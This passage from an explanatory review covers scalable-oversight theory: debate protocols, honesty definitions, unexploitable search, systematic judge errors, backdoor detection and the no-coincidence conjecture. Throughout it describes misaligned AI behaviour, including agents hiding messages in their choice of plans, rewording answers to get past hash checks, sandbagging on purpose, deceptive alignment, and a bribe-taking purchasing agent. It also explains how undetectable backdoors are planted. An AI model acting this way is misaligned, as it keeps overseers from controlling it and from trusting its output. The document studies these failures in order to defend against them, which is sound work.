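In the last column, twenty reports justify less confidence than five. Twenty independent reporters who are each wrong 20% of the time would all be right only about 1% of the time, so perfect agreement suggests that the reporters copied each other.

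UK AISI worries about this because AI systems will often supply the evidence for their own claims, and could offer many pieces of it that only look independent. Human judges also share biases, so adding more judges may not help. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the same risk in AI-generated safety research, where the uncertainties in different outputs may be correlated. Developers who treat those outputs as independent may become overconfident that a new AI agent is safe.

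The 2025 recipe required each piece of evidence to stay reliable whatever the other pieces showed, which is a weaker condition than full statistical independence. The copied news reports fail this test, because if four of them are wrong, the fifth is certainly wrong too. Each piece also had to be very reliable. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and a question 1,000 bits long, it could be wrong at most once in 40,000 times. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they chose this figure for convenience. Evidence that is right two thirds of the time would also work, if the amount of it grew by a factor proportional to $\log(n/\epsilon)$.

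Independence no longer appears in the revised theorem, but people who use the theorem still have to think about it. In the drug example, they have to trust the agreed rule that 50 sound studies out of 99 are enough. If researchers who found no effect never published their results, every published study could be sound and the conclusion could still be wrong. Debating individual studies would not reveal this, because the fault is in the rule.

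Testing for independence is hard because five agreeing reports look the same whether or not the reporters copied each other. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that confirming $s$-supportedness requires outside knowledge, such as where the evidence came from, and not just more questions to the judge.

One could test whether sources are independent by using questions whose answers people later learn. Suppose two sources are each wrong about 100 questions out of 1,000. If they are independent, they should both be wrong about roughly ten. If they are both wrong about 60, each has a 60% chance of being wrong when the other is, and a vote between them is worth much less than it seems. This test could work in engineering and parts of science, but it would be harder to apply to conceptual questions, where three arguments for the same conclusion may share a premise nobody has noticed.

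UK AISI also asks whether debate could settle questions about independence. It seems better suited to proving dependence. If Bob claims that two studies used the same patients, a judge can check the records. But to show that the studies have nothing important in common, Alice has to rule out every possible link. This is the kind of fragile argument that debate handles badly. A protocol could put the burden on Bob to find a link, but it would then miss any link he couldn't find.

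Theoretical work since August 2025 has mostly worked around this problem. Besides majority votes, Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question. Rephrasing helps with careless mistakes, but someone who misunderstands the question may misunderstand the new wording in the same way.

### Correct or merely honest?

For problems without a stable argument, UK AISI asks whether theorists could prove something weaker than correctness, namely that debate returns the model's genuine best guess. This might require less stability and less computing power.

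UK AISI gives a first attempt at defining honesty. Let $M(x)$ be a run of the computation that answers question $x$. The system is honest if no small circuit with access to models in $\mathcal A$, the set of strategies available to Alice, can distinguish correct runs from incorrect ones more than $O(\epsilon)$ better than chance. The idea is that a lying system has information about which of its answers are false, so a small circuit could use that information to pick them out.

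Suppose a model has learned that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers but says stress causes them because human raters prefer that answer. A small program can give the model the same question in a setting where it has no incentive to please anyone, compare the two answers, and mark the first as incorrect. If the model often gives answers like the first, it correctly fails the test.

Nobody can find out whether Julius Caesar had an odd number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon. A model that answers "odd" meets the definition of honesty, because no program can tell whether it is right. That seems reasonable for a guess, but the model would also meet the definition if it claimed to be certain, since the definition ignores confidence. A model that claimed 99% confidence on a thousand such questions would be right about 500 times, and most people would not call it honest. A better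 definition should cover the model's stated confidence as well as its answers.

The definition works less well for a model that is sincerely wrong. Suppose a model learned medicine only from old textbooks and believes that stress causes ulcers. It gives the same answer however anyone asks, so it ought to count as honest. But the definition covers *every* small circuit, including those nobody knows how to find. One of them marks every answer about ulcers as incorrect. If enough of the questions are about ulcers, this circuit does much better than chance, and the sincere model fails. Another model of the same size may have learned that bacteria cause ulcers, and the circuit can query that model instead.

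As written, the definition requires a model's mistakes to be unpredictable, which is a much stronger condition than sincerity. Theorists could weaken the definition by counting only programs that consult the model and that someone could find without knowing the right answers.

The stronger condition may still be useful for safety. In the debate safety case, an agent with a low average error rate could save its errors for the run where they would do the most harm. It would have to recognise that run, and a small program that consults the agent could recognise it too. An agent that met the definition therefore could not choose its errors this way.

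This depends on what "better than chance" means. If only 0.1% of runs are incorrect, a program that marks every run as correct is right 99.9% of the time. A perfect detector improves on this by 0.1 percentage points, which might fall within the definition's tolerance of $O(\epsilon)$. Testing each program on equal numbers of correct and incorrect runs would fix this, because a perfect detector would then score 100% and guessing would score 50%.

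### The Bayesian variant

UK AISI also asks whether similar results are possible for Bayesian forms of scalable oversight. It cites a 2025 paper in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would weigh competing explanations of its data and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, has a grant from the Alignment Project.

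A Bayesian system could represent the copied news reports directly, using a graph with one node for the press agency and arrows from it to the five reports, and then calculate an 80% chance that the factory is closed. UK AISI asks whether such a system could work with weaker assumptions about independence. The system would not have to assume that the reports are independent, but either it or somebody else would have to get the graph right.

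The calculation is also a problem. With 100 unknown yes-or-no facts there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, and an exact answer may depend on all of them. There are shortcuts for simple graphs, such as chains, but a tangled graph can encode a logic puzzle. Take the formula from the earlier example of a debate:

$$(x\lor y)\land(y\lor z)\land(\lnot y\lor\lnot z)$$

Suppose three fair coins decide whether $x$, $y$ and $z$ are true. The formula is true for three of the eight outcomes, so its probability is 3/8. For a formula with 300 variables, the probability is above zero exactly when some combination of values makes the formula true. A system that could always calculate this probability quickly could therefore solve every problem in NP.

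UK AISI describes the time needed as exponential in general, and nobody has found a method that always runs in polynomial time.

UK AISI therefore suggests aiming for probabilities that an observer with limited computing power cannot distinguish from the exact ones. Suppose half of a large set of puzzles have solutions, and no fast test can identify which ones better than guessing. A system that gives each puzzle a 50% chance of having a solution is good enough, although an ideal reasoner would know the answer to every one. Bob has to meet the same standard in prover-estimator debate, so parts of that proof might carry over.

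A Bayesian theorem would also have to deal with starting probabilities. Two systems can reason perfectly from the same evidence and still disagree because they started with different probabilities. The judge in a debate can check whether a study is sound, but has no similar way to check whether a starting probability should have been 5% or 20%. Theorists would have to fix these probabilities in advance, or show that with enough evidence they make little difference.

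## Tasks with many acceptable answers, and judges who err systematically

Suppose debate worked so well that an agent never gave an answer its judges would reject. The agent could still do harm by choosing which acceptable answer to give. It would also learn any mistake that most judges make.

### Eight good plans

On tasks such as coding or research advice, many answers earn about the same reward. A misaligned model could choose answers that serve a hidden aim, such as ones that leave openings for a later attack. Pfau and Irving (2025) call this the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search*.

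Suppose a developer asks an agent for a plan to test a new training method. Eight plans are equally good, but two of them install a software package with a security hole. An agent that picks at random installs the package about five times in 20 requests. An agent that selects for the hole installs the package all 20 times and earns the same reward. Debate doesn't catch this, because the claim "this is a good plan" is true every time. The agent can also use its choices to send a message. Each choice among eight plans conveys three bits, so 20 requests convey 60 bits, enough to spell any twelve-letter word.

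Pfau and Irving formalise the problem with a reward $R(x,y)$ between 0 and 1 for giving answer $y$ to question $x$. The misaligned agent has one of two goals:

- to score highly on a secret reward function $S$ as well as on $R$;
- to encode extra bits $z$ in its answer, so that someone who sees $y$ can recover them.

They ask for a game in which, at any approximate equilibrium, the agent can neither send hidden messages nor optimise for a secret reward, while its average visible reward stays within $\varepsilon$ of a near-optimal agent's. Blocking hidden messages would roughly block secret rewards too, because an agent with little control over which answer comes out can't optimise for much besides the visible reward.

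UK AISI describes unexploitable search as forcing a model to randomise its performance over every adversarial side-objective it can access. In the example, any feature the agent secretly prefers should appear in the agent's plans about as often as it does among the eight good plans, which is 25% of the time for the faulty package.

### Why hashing fails

A natural remedy is to reward the agent for varying its answers. Some methods train the agent to choose each answer with a probability proportional to its reward, which would solve the problem if training reached the exact optimum. Pfau and Irving expect that optimum to be intractable in most cases, and an agent that falls short of it can vary the wrong things. If each plan has 1,000 possible wordings, an agent that always recommends plan 3 in a random wording produces about ten bits of randomness, while an agent that picks a random plan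 but always words it the same way produces only three bits.

Another idea uses hash functions from cryptography, which turn any text into a string of bits that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The developer could pick a new hash function for each request and accept only answers whose hash is $k$ zeros. About one text in $2^k$ would pass. If each plan had only one wording, then with $k=3$ about one of the eight plans would pass, and the agent would have to recommend it.

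But an agent that wants plan 3 can write it down, check the hash, change "begin" to "start" and try again. This takes about eight tries on average, and ten such choices between synonyms give the agent 1,024 wordings to try.

A small $k$ is easy to evade, but making $k$ larger doesn't solve the problem. To use up the freedom in the wording as well, $k$ would have to match the number of bits the wording can vary by. Pfau and Irving think this could be thousands for code, where a model can vary whitespace, comments and variable names. At $k=1{,}000$, even an honest agent would need about $10^{301}$ tries, which is impossible.

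UK AISI therefore asks how to restrict only the parts of an answer that matter. The developer could hash the plan's number in the list of eight, but real tasks have no such list, so the developer needs a way to decide which texts express the same plan. If this method ignores a package's version number, the agent can still choose the version with the hole. If it treats every difference as meaningful, the agent can again reword its plan until it passes the hash. Even with a perfect list, a random three-bit hash would reject all eight plans about a third of the time.

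UK AISI also suggests proving that a system makes no use of its free choices. Observing the choices can't establish this, because a message encrypted in them would look as random as coin tosses.

### Underperforming to keep its freedom

The developer also has to decide how tight to make the restriction. With hashing, the usual method would be to increase $k$ until the reward drops, which indicates that few good answers are left.

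Suppose there are 64 equally good plans and the developer has found a way to hash their meaning. An honest agent keeps finding good plans until $k$ is around six. A misaligned agent could start giving poor answers at $k=3$, even though about eight good plans still pass. The developer would conclude that the restriction was too tight and go back to $k=2$, which leaves the misaligned agent about 16 good plans to choose from.

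UK AISI asks for restrictions that resist this kind of sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* proposes sampling many answers from a trusted model to address exploration hacking, and this idea could be adapted as a partial check on sandbagging. If the trusted model finds a good plan at $k=3$, the agent's failure is suspicious. But a weaker model may miss plans the agent could have found, so the check gives only a lower bound.

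### A game that rewards variety

Pfau and Irving propose a game in place of a fixed restriction. Bob secretly chooses a test that marks some answers as "evil", and Alice then gives an answer. She wins if the test doesn't mark it. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an unmarked answer that scores about as well.

If Bob has unlimited computing power, his best strategy is to pick one of the eight plans at random and leave it unmarked. If Alice never recommends plan 5, he can leave only plan 5 unmarked and win every time, so she has to recommend all eight equally often. Pfau and Irving also assume that every bad answer has a good one near it with similar reward, such as the same plan with a safe package. In that case, at least half of Alice's answers are good.

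Pfau and Irving acknowledge that this is the same equilibrium that the methods for varying answers aim at. They hope to reach it faster by limiting Bob to tests that a short prompt can define. Each test would mark any answer to which a language model assigns a lower probability with the prompt than without it. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would gain nothing by varying the names. This works only if short prompts can describe every difference that matters for safety, and if Bob doesn't share Alice's hidden aim.

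A commenter on the post objected that Bob can also reverse a test. If Alice always avoids security holes, Bob can mark every answer that has no hole. The game would then push Alice to include a hole about half the time. The reply was that Bob would usually prefer more specific tests, such as whether a plan draws on a particular paper, and that the game could still stop Alice from pursuing the same hidden aim across many requests. It conceded that the game probably couldn't keep the total number of backdoors in code low.

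The objection seems right for security holes, since any attacker can exploit one regardless of why the agent left it. The game looks more promising where harm requires many coordinated choices, as when advice slowly steers a research programme.

The commenter preferred to penalise the agent for departing from what a human would do. If people choose the faulty package in 25% of cases and the agent always chooses it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of this difference, is at least two bits per request. This penalty targets anomalous choices directly, but it needs many human examples and may prevent the agent from outperforming people where it could.

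According to another reply on the post, a convincing test would be to train a model to write vulnerable code and then see whether the game brings the rate of vulnerabilities back to normal. In August 2025, UK AISI listed such tests among questions on which it knew of no prior work. No published theorem or experiment seems to have settled whether the game works.

### When most judges make the same mistake

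Training can average out random errors by judges, but not errors that most of them share. The table shows how often a majority vote is wrong when judges decide independently. In the middle column, each judge has a 20% chance of being wrong. In the last column, that chance is 60% because the question misleads most people.

| Number of judges | Each wrong 20% of the time | Each wrong 60% of the time |
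|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 75% |
| 51 | Less than 0.001% | 93% |

More judges make the second kind of error worse. Misleading questions may be rare, but a debater can learn to steer towards them. If people are wrong about 1% of questions and every debate ends on one of those, the judges are wrong every time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly argues that in AI-generated research, optimisation concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

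In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to each judge one AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a tactic meant to exploit a known bias, such as jargon, fallacies or extra length. The tactics moved verdicts towards that side, whether or not it was right, by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 30% of judges could tell which side had used a tactic. Speaking order had a larger effect, with judges right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

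The experiment is better evidence about judges than about debate. Liu and colleagues rewrote the manipulative side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the jargon or the fallacy. They also kept only debates in which the tactic had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, which may have made the effect larger.

Other results are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about scientific and technological discoveries raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% but did not improve the accuracy of weaker AI judges. The AI result matters for the debate safety case, where a model imitating people does most of the judging. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They report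 that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* proposes testing remedies such as pooling judgements, giving judges more time, letting them discuss a case, and giving more weight to confident answers. Pooling alone fails in the last column of the table. Weighting by confidence helps only if judges are less confident when they are wrong.

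### Letting Bob overrule the judge

When researchers know of a bias, Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claims it affects. For example, if people are bad at combining small probabilities, Bob could object whenever Alice asks a judge to combine them.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) considers biases that nobody has identified. He assumes only that people are wrong about at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$. Bob may then choose any set of questions that makes up at most $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$ and change the judge's answers to them however he likes. He doesn't have to know where people are actually wrong. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every set of errors Bob could introduce.

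In the earlier drug example, Alice needs 50 sound studies out of 99 and has 66. If $\mu$ covers only these 99 judgements and $\varepsilon$ is 10%, Bob can overturn nine of them. That leaves her with 57, so she still wins. If she had started with 55, she would have lost. In UK AISI's May 2025 description of the idea, the protocol could report uncertainty in such a case.

Choosing $\mu$ is a serious difficulty. Suppose it covers 10,000 ordinary medical questions, including these 99, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Bob can then overturn 100 answers, enough to reject all of Alice's evidence. The researcher Wei Dai raised this objection in a comment, using the example of an oracle that knows which computer programs eventually stop. The answers relevant to any one program are such a tiny fraction of the total that Bob could rewrite all of them.

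Measuring errors on ordinary questions can also make the protocol too lenient. Trained debaters may ask judges very strange questions, and people who answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly could get most of the strange ones wrong. Irving notes that developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could set $\varepsilon$ without knowing the right answers. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes supply better answers to compare against. Otherwise, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". A value chosen this way depends on what the system can tolerate rather than on how often people are wrong. It is also open to the same manipulation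 as the hash, since an agent could underperform to keep $\varepsilon$ low.

Bob's set of questions may be far too large to write down. Irving suggests adapting cross-examination, so that a copy of Bob saved at the start, called Cliff, decides whether to reject each question as it comes up. Sampling from $\mu$ checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out in advance which errors could matter anywhere in the debate.

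UK AISI asks for a version in which the estimator in prover-estimator debate blocks questions. The estimator has limited computing power, so it could block only sets of questions that it can describe efficiently, and Irving was unsure what guarantee would remain. Any version would also work poorly for arguments with an indispensable step, because Bob could block that step.

### Partial answers from later theorems

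Two protocols from 2026 tolerate some shared errors, although neither was designed to detect bias. Chen and colleagues count errors only among the questions that come up in a computation, which avoids Wei Dai's objection. If the result stays correct when any 5% of the answers are wrong, and people are systematically wrong about 3% of the questions, the verifier must make sure that the prover has falsified no more than another 2%. Chen and colleagues use $2/\varepsilon$ random checks, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of falsified answers that can be tolerated, so allowing for the bias raises the number of checks from 40 to 100.

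In the protocol by Li and colleagues, the relevant distribution is how often Bob picks each final question. With $\rho=4$ and three rounds, wrong judgements can overturn the conclusion only if they cover at least one in 64 of his picks. A bias that affects 1% of his picks therefore can't overturn it, but one that affects 5% might. In a debate on a particular subject, a bias about that subject could easily affect more than that. Neither protocol can detect this, because both check the models' claims against the same people's answers.

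## Backdoors, rare failures and heuristic arguments

Debate is a way of questioning a model. A developer could also inspect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, to look for bad behaviour that questioning has not revealed. UK AISI asks complexity theorists how much such an inspection could find.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that alters its behaviour only on a particular trigger input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on past applications. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

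Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the bank may be unable to detect the backdoor. Someone can plant a backdoor of this kind in any classifier, and if the bank can only query the model, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input where the altered model differs from the original. For some simple learning methods, the backdoor stays hidden even if the bank can read all the weights and the training data.

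The second result matters more for inspection, but it covers methods much simpler than those behind language models and concerns backdoors planted on purpose. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce cryptography by accident. The result still rules out a general test that would find every backdoor in every model.

### A game between attacker and defender

The bank has to judge the model before it has seen a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, make the task easier by letting the defender wait until a suspicious input arrives. The work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. It defines defence as a game about a class of yes-or-no functions $\mathcal F$, such as all decision trees of a certain size:

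1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal D$ and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. A random draw from $\mathcal D$ picks the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

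The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some strategy wins at least that often against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time.

The attacker must not know the trigger when choosing $f$. Suppose each function is a lock that opens with one code. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could make it the code of the original lock, then switch to a lock with a different random code. The defender would see a random lock and a code that doesn't open it, whether given the original lock with a random input or the new lock with the trigger.

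With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "yes above some threshold" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule says yes to a lower number and no to a higher one. For a class of VC dimension $d$, the best possible confidence is

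$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor.

To detect a backdoor, the defender labels random inputs with the function it received, learns a new function from them, and checks whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. A rare backdoor will usually be missing from the examples, so the new function won't contain it. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and takes a majority vote. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender can win roughly 98.5% of games with about 200,000 examples per vote. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, the method gives no guarantee. Unlike in ordinary testing, rarer backdoors are easier to catch here, because the attacker needs a more unusual function to produce them.

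### Defence without learning

The learning step in this proof takes exponential time. A faster method works for any class that is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm, given random examples labelled by any function in the class, will probably find a function that is right on almost all inputs. Christiano and colleagues show that every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable, but not every efficiently defendable class is efficiently PAC learnable.

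Their counterexample uses functions that are effectively random. Nobody can learn a random function from examples, but any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't substitute one that differs on only a few. If each function is allowed one written-in exception, the defender can still read the description and check whether the suspicious input is that exception. The counterexample formally settles the question, but the functions are contrived, and the proof gives them access to a random oracle that real programs don't have.

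The agenda therefore includes the problem of finding a *natural* class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. The table shows what Christiano and colleagues knew in 2024. The results in its last two rows rely on the assumption that certain cryptographic problems are hard.

| Class of functions | Efficiently learnable? | Efficiently defendable? |
|---|---|---|
| Random functions with one visible exception | No | Yes |
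| Decision trees of polynomial size, on uniformly random inputs | Unknown from random examples alone | Yes |
| Circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth | No | Unknown |
| All circuits of polynomial size | No | No |

Decision trees illustrate defence without learning. A tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Each check splits the random inputs that reach it in half, so a leaf 30 checks deep receives about one input in a billion. An attacker who wants to change very few answers needs a deep leaf.

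Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor may affect at most one input in $2^{41}$, or about two trillion. Fewer than one random input in 2,000 reaches a leaf more than 20 questions deep in the original tree. If the trigger reaches a leaf at most 20 deep in the original tree, it must reach one at least 21 deep in the backdoored tree, or the trees would disagree on too many inputs. So the defender can run the tree it is given once on each input and flag any that goes deeper than 20, without any learning or examples.

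Christiano and colleagues call a defence like this mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answer. They suggest circuits of logarithmic depth, where an input passes through relatively few layers of gates, as the next class to try. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, even though every gate in it receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight. Looking for gates that receive a combination they would almost never get by chance would therefore miss this backdoor. A defence would probably have to rewrite the formula first.

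The motivation for mechanistic defences is deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model cooperates when it detects signs of training and stops when they are missing. Such a model resembles a backdoored function whose trigger is the absence of those signs. If learning produced the deception, learning a replacement from the same data may reproduce it. A defence that detected the mechanism the model uses to recognise training would avoid this problem.

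Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, since nothing makes a deceptive model's trigger random. But the developer has a record of the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks. In the proof that general circuits are indefensible, a defender who had seen how the attacker built the function could find the trigger easily. Christiano and colleagues would like to see versions of the game that give the defender this kind of information.

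### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how to remove backdoors without first detecting them, using a technique from the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program for addition gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find 27 + 58, a user picks a random number, say 40, asks for 27 + 40 and 58 − 40, and then asks for the sum of the two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this many times with different random numbers, the majority result is correct. Sabotaging only the answer to "27 + 58" has almost no effect, because the user almost never asks that question.

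Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models whose correct answers lie close to a linear function. If house prices change at a constant rate in any direction, the defender can calculate a suspicious house's price from two random houses that lie on a line with it. The defender repeats this for many random pairs and takes the median. This needs no labelled examples, whereas fitting a new linear model to 1,000 features would take on the order of 1,000. However, small errors grow with the number of features. To guarantee a price within £1,000, the basic method needs a model accurate to 5p on most houses. Similar methods exist for polynomials. For functions such as shallow decision trees, a defender can efficiently produce a whole clean model.

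These results rest on different assumptions from the defendability game. The attacker may choose the input, and the defender only needs to query the model. But the defender has to know that the true answers follow a simple pattern, and nobody can say that about the right response to a request for research advice. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems.

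Most research on backdoors in language models involves poisoned training data, where the attacker adds examples that teach the model to respond to a trigger. More recently, Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if the trigger condition enters training only through the labels of such examples, it can't be cryptographically hard to reconstruct. The model learned the condition from labelled examples, so a defender with equally many can reconstruct it by repeating the training run. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the reconstruction either both worked or both failed.

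This result doesn't contradict the 2022 one, in which the attacker tampers with the randomness used in training. It is mildly encouraging for alignment, because a model that learned a bad behavior in ordinary training would also have learned from data when to produce it. But Kaneko's defender starts with examples of triggered inputs, which a developer who suspects a model of deception doesn't have.

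### Eliciting bad contexts

UK AISI calls the search for such examples "eliciting bad contexts", after a 2025 paper by Irving and others. The question is whether a model contains enough information for someone to construct contexts in which it might behave maliciously.

Suppose a purchasing agent is honest in every test but favours suppliers who offer it something in return, if the invoices look real. The developer has tested it only on invented suppliers, which the agent recognises as invented. If the developer could work out from the agent what makes an invoice look real to it, they could write invoices that pass, see the bad behaviour, and train the agent out of it. More generally, a solution would let developers build training data that resembles deployment closely enough for good behaviour in training to carry over. The debate safety case relies on continued training to correct an agent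 that turns dishonest after release, but with this kind of data developers could correct it before release.

Finding an input that triggers a model's misbehaviour may be impossible in general, because recognising such an input is easier than producing one. For example, a model might misbehave only when shown the two prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. An inspector could read the number in the weights and understand exactly what the trigger is, but would still be unable to find the factors and write the input.

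UK AISI suggests modelling a neural network as a small circuit that calls heuristic functions, which might exclude such cases. The model represents a future in which researchers understand the top level of a network's reasoning but not the parts that feed into it. In the purchasing agent, one heuristic might estimate whether an invoice looks real and another whether anyone will check it. The circuit takes the bribe if the first outputs yes and the second outputs no. Theorists have used similar models to study privacy and fairness. In prover-estimator debate, the tests that compare Bob's probabilities with the truth are small circuits that query Alice.

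The hope is that a small circuit is too small to perform cryptography. To check the factors of the 617-digit number, the circuit would have to multiply two numbers of about 309 digits, which takes over a million gates by the method taught in school. A circuit that combines ten yes-or-no heuristics has only 1,024 possible inputs, so a developer can try them all to see which ones lead to misbehaviour.

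The developer still needs a real context that produces the bad combination, and there may not be one. The multiplication could also be hidden inside a heuristic, so the model helps only under some assumption about what heuristics can compute. Kaneko's theorem suggests assuming that each heuristic was learned from labelled examples, but nobody seems to have worked this out. UK AISI asks whether eliciting bad contexts is possible "in a nontrivial way" in any version of the problem. It also asks whether susceptibilities, a tool from singular learning theory, could show which changes to the training data would produce a given change in behaviour.

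### The no-coincidence conjecture

Even a thorough inspection is unlikely to prove that a large network never misbehaves, so the agenda asks for a way to formalise heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs but which a machine could still check. A heuristic argument typically assumes quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for any digit to be favoured.

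The mathematician Timothy Gowers generalised this into the principle that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman turns a version of this principle into a precise conjecture about circuits.

The circuits are reversible, meaning that every gate, and therefore the whole circuit, gives different outputs for different inputs. Each takes $3n$ bits and returns $3n$ bits. Let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, which reads a circuit $C$ and a string of advice $\pi$, such that:

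- for every circuit $C$ with property $P$, there is some $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ that makes $V$ accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such $\pi$ exists.

A random circuit here has $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates. Each gate is chosen uniformly at random from the 40,320 reversible functions that take three bits and return three. The wires between layers are connected at random.

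When $n=20$, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, each of these has about a one in a million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million such cases. The chance of none is roughly $e^{-2^{20}}$, or $10^{-455{,}000}$.

But some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, and the advice string could describe this. Under the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some feature that a short advice string can describe in a form that $V$ can check.

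The advice doesn't have to prove that a circuit has the property. By the same kind of estimate, a circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the rest has the property with probability $1/e$, or about 37%. $V$ must accept every such circuit that has the property, and it has no obvious way to tell these from the others, so it will probably accept many that don't.

ARC discarded other versions before settling on this one. One was about circuits that always output 1, but $V$ could check this well enough by trying a few random inputs, and many random circuits always give the same output.

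### Is the conjecture true?

A counting argument makes the conjecture plausible. For $n=20$, there are fewer than $10^{70{,}000}$ circuits of the random kind. If each had a $10^{-455{,}000}$ chance of having the property by accident, almost certainly none would, and any circuits that do have it would need another explanation. Much larger circuits are numerous enough to include accidental cases, but $V$ is allowed time polynomial in the size of the circuit, so it could check every relevant input directly.

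There is also a little experimental support. Neyman reports that when small reversible circuits had the property, the reason they had it was obvious from looking at them. But small circuits have less room for obscure structure, so this is weak evidence about large ones.

Obfuscation does not refute the conjecture, which requires only that suitable advice exists. Suppose someone scrambled the description of the circuit that flips every bit until no efficient algorithm could determine what it does. The advice could record the original circuit and the random choices used to scramble it, and $V$ could repeat the scrambling and compare the results. But the conjecture would be of little help to an inspector, who would have to find the advice.

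The main reason to doubt the conjecture is that $V$ is a single algorithm that has to recognise every reason a circuit might have the property, including reasons no mathematician has thought of. If $V$ also had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every true claim of the form "this puzzle has no solution" has a short proof. Most complexity theorists think NP ≠ coNP. The conjecture is much weaker, since $V$ may be wrong about 1% of random circuits and any number of specially built ones. But the 99% requirement is stronger than it seems, because *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

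No proof or refutation of the conjecture seems to have appeared by late 2026. The agenda asks theorists to prove it, but the Alignment Research Center thinks that, if true, it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, so no human or AI could settle it from those axioms. A proof would have to show that no circuit has the property by chance. Such a coincidence is extremely unlikely but may be impossible to rule out. A more realistic goal is to find a specific $V$ that probably works, which would amount to a formal language for heuristic arguments.

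A refutation of the conjecture could be just as valuable. ARC regards a trained network's good performance as a coincidence in Gowers's sense, because a random network would perform far worse. It bases its research on the belief that such coincidences have an explanation, and it would consider changing direction if the conjecture were false for an interesting reason. According to the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and had not worked on it directly for some time.

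### Estimating rare failures without sampling

ARC has moved on to how to estimate the probability of a rare output, a more practical question that also appears in the agenda. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one request in 100 million. A test with a million random requests will miss this 99% of the time, but a service that handles a billion requests a day will produce about ten catastrophes daily.

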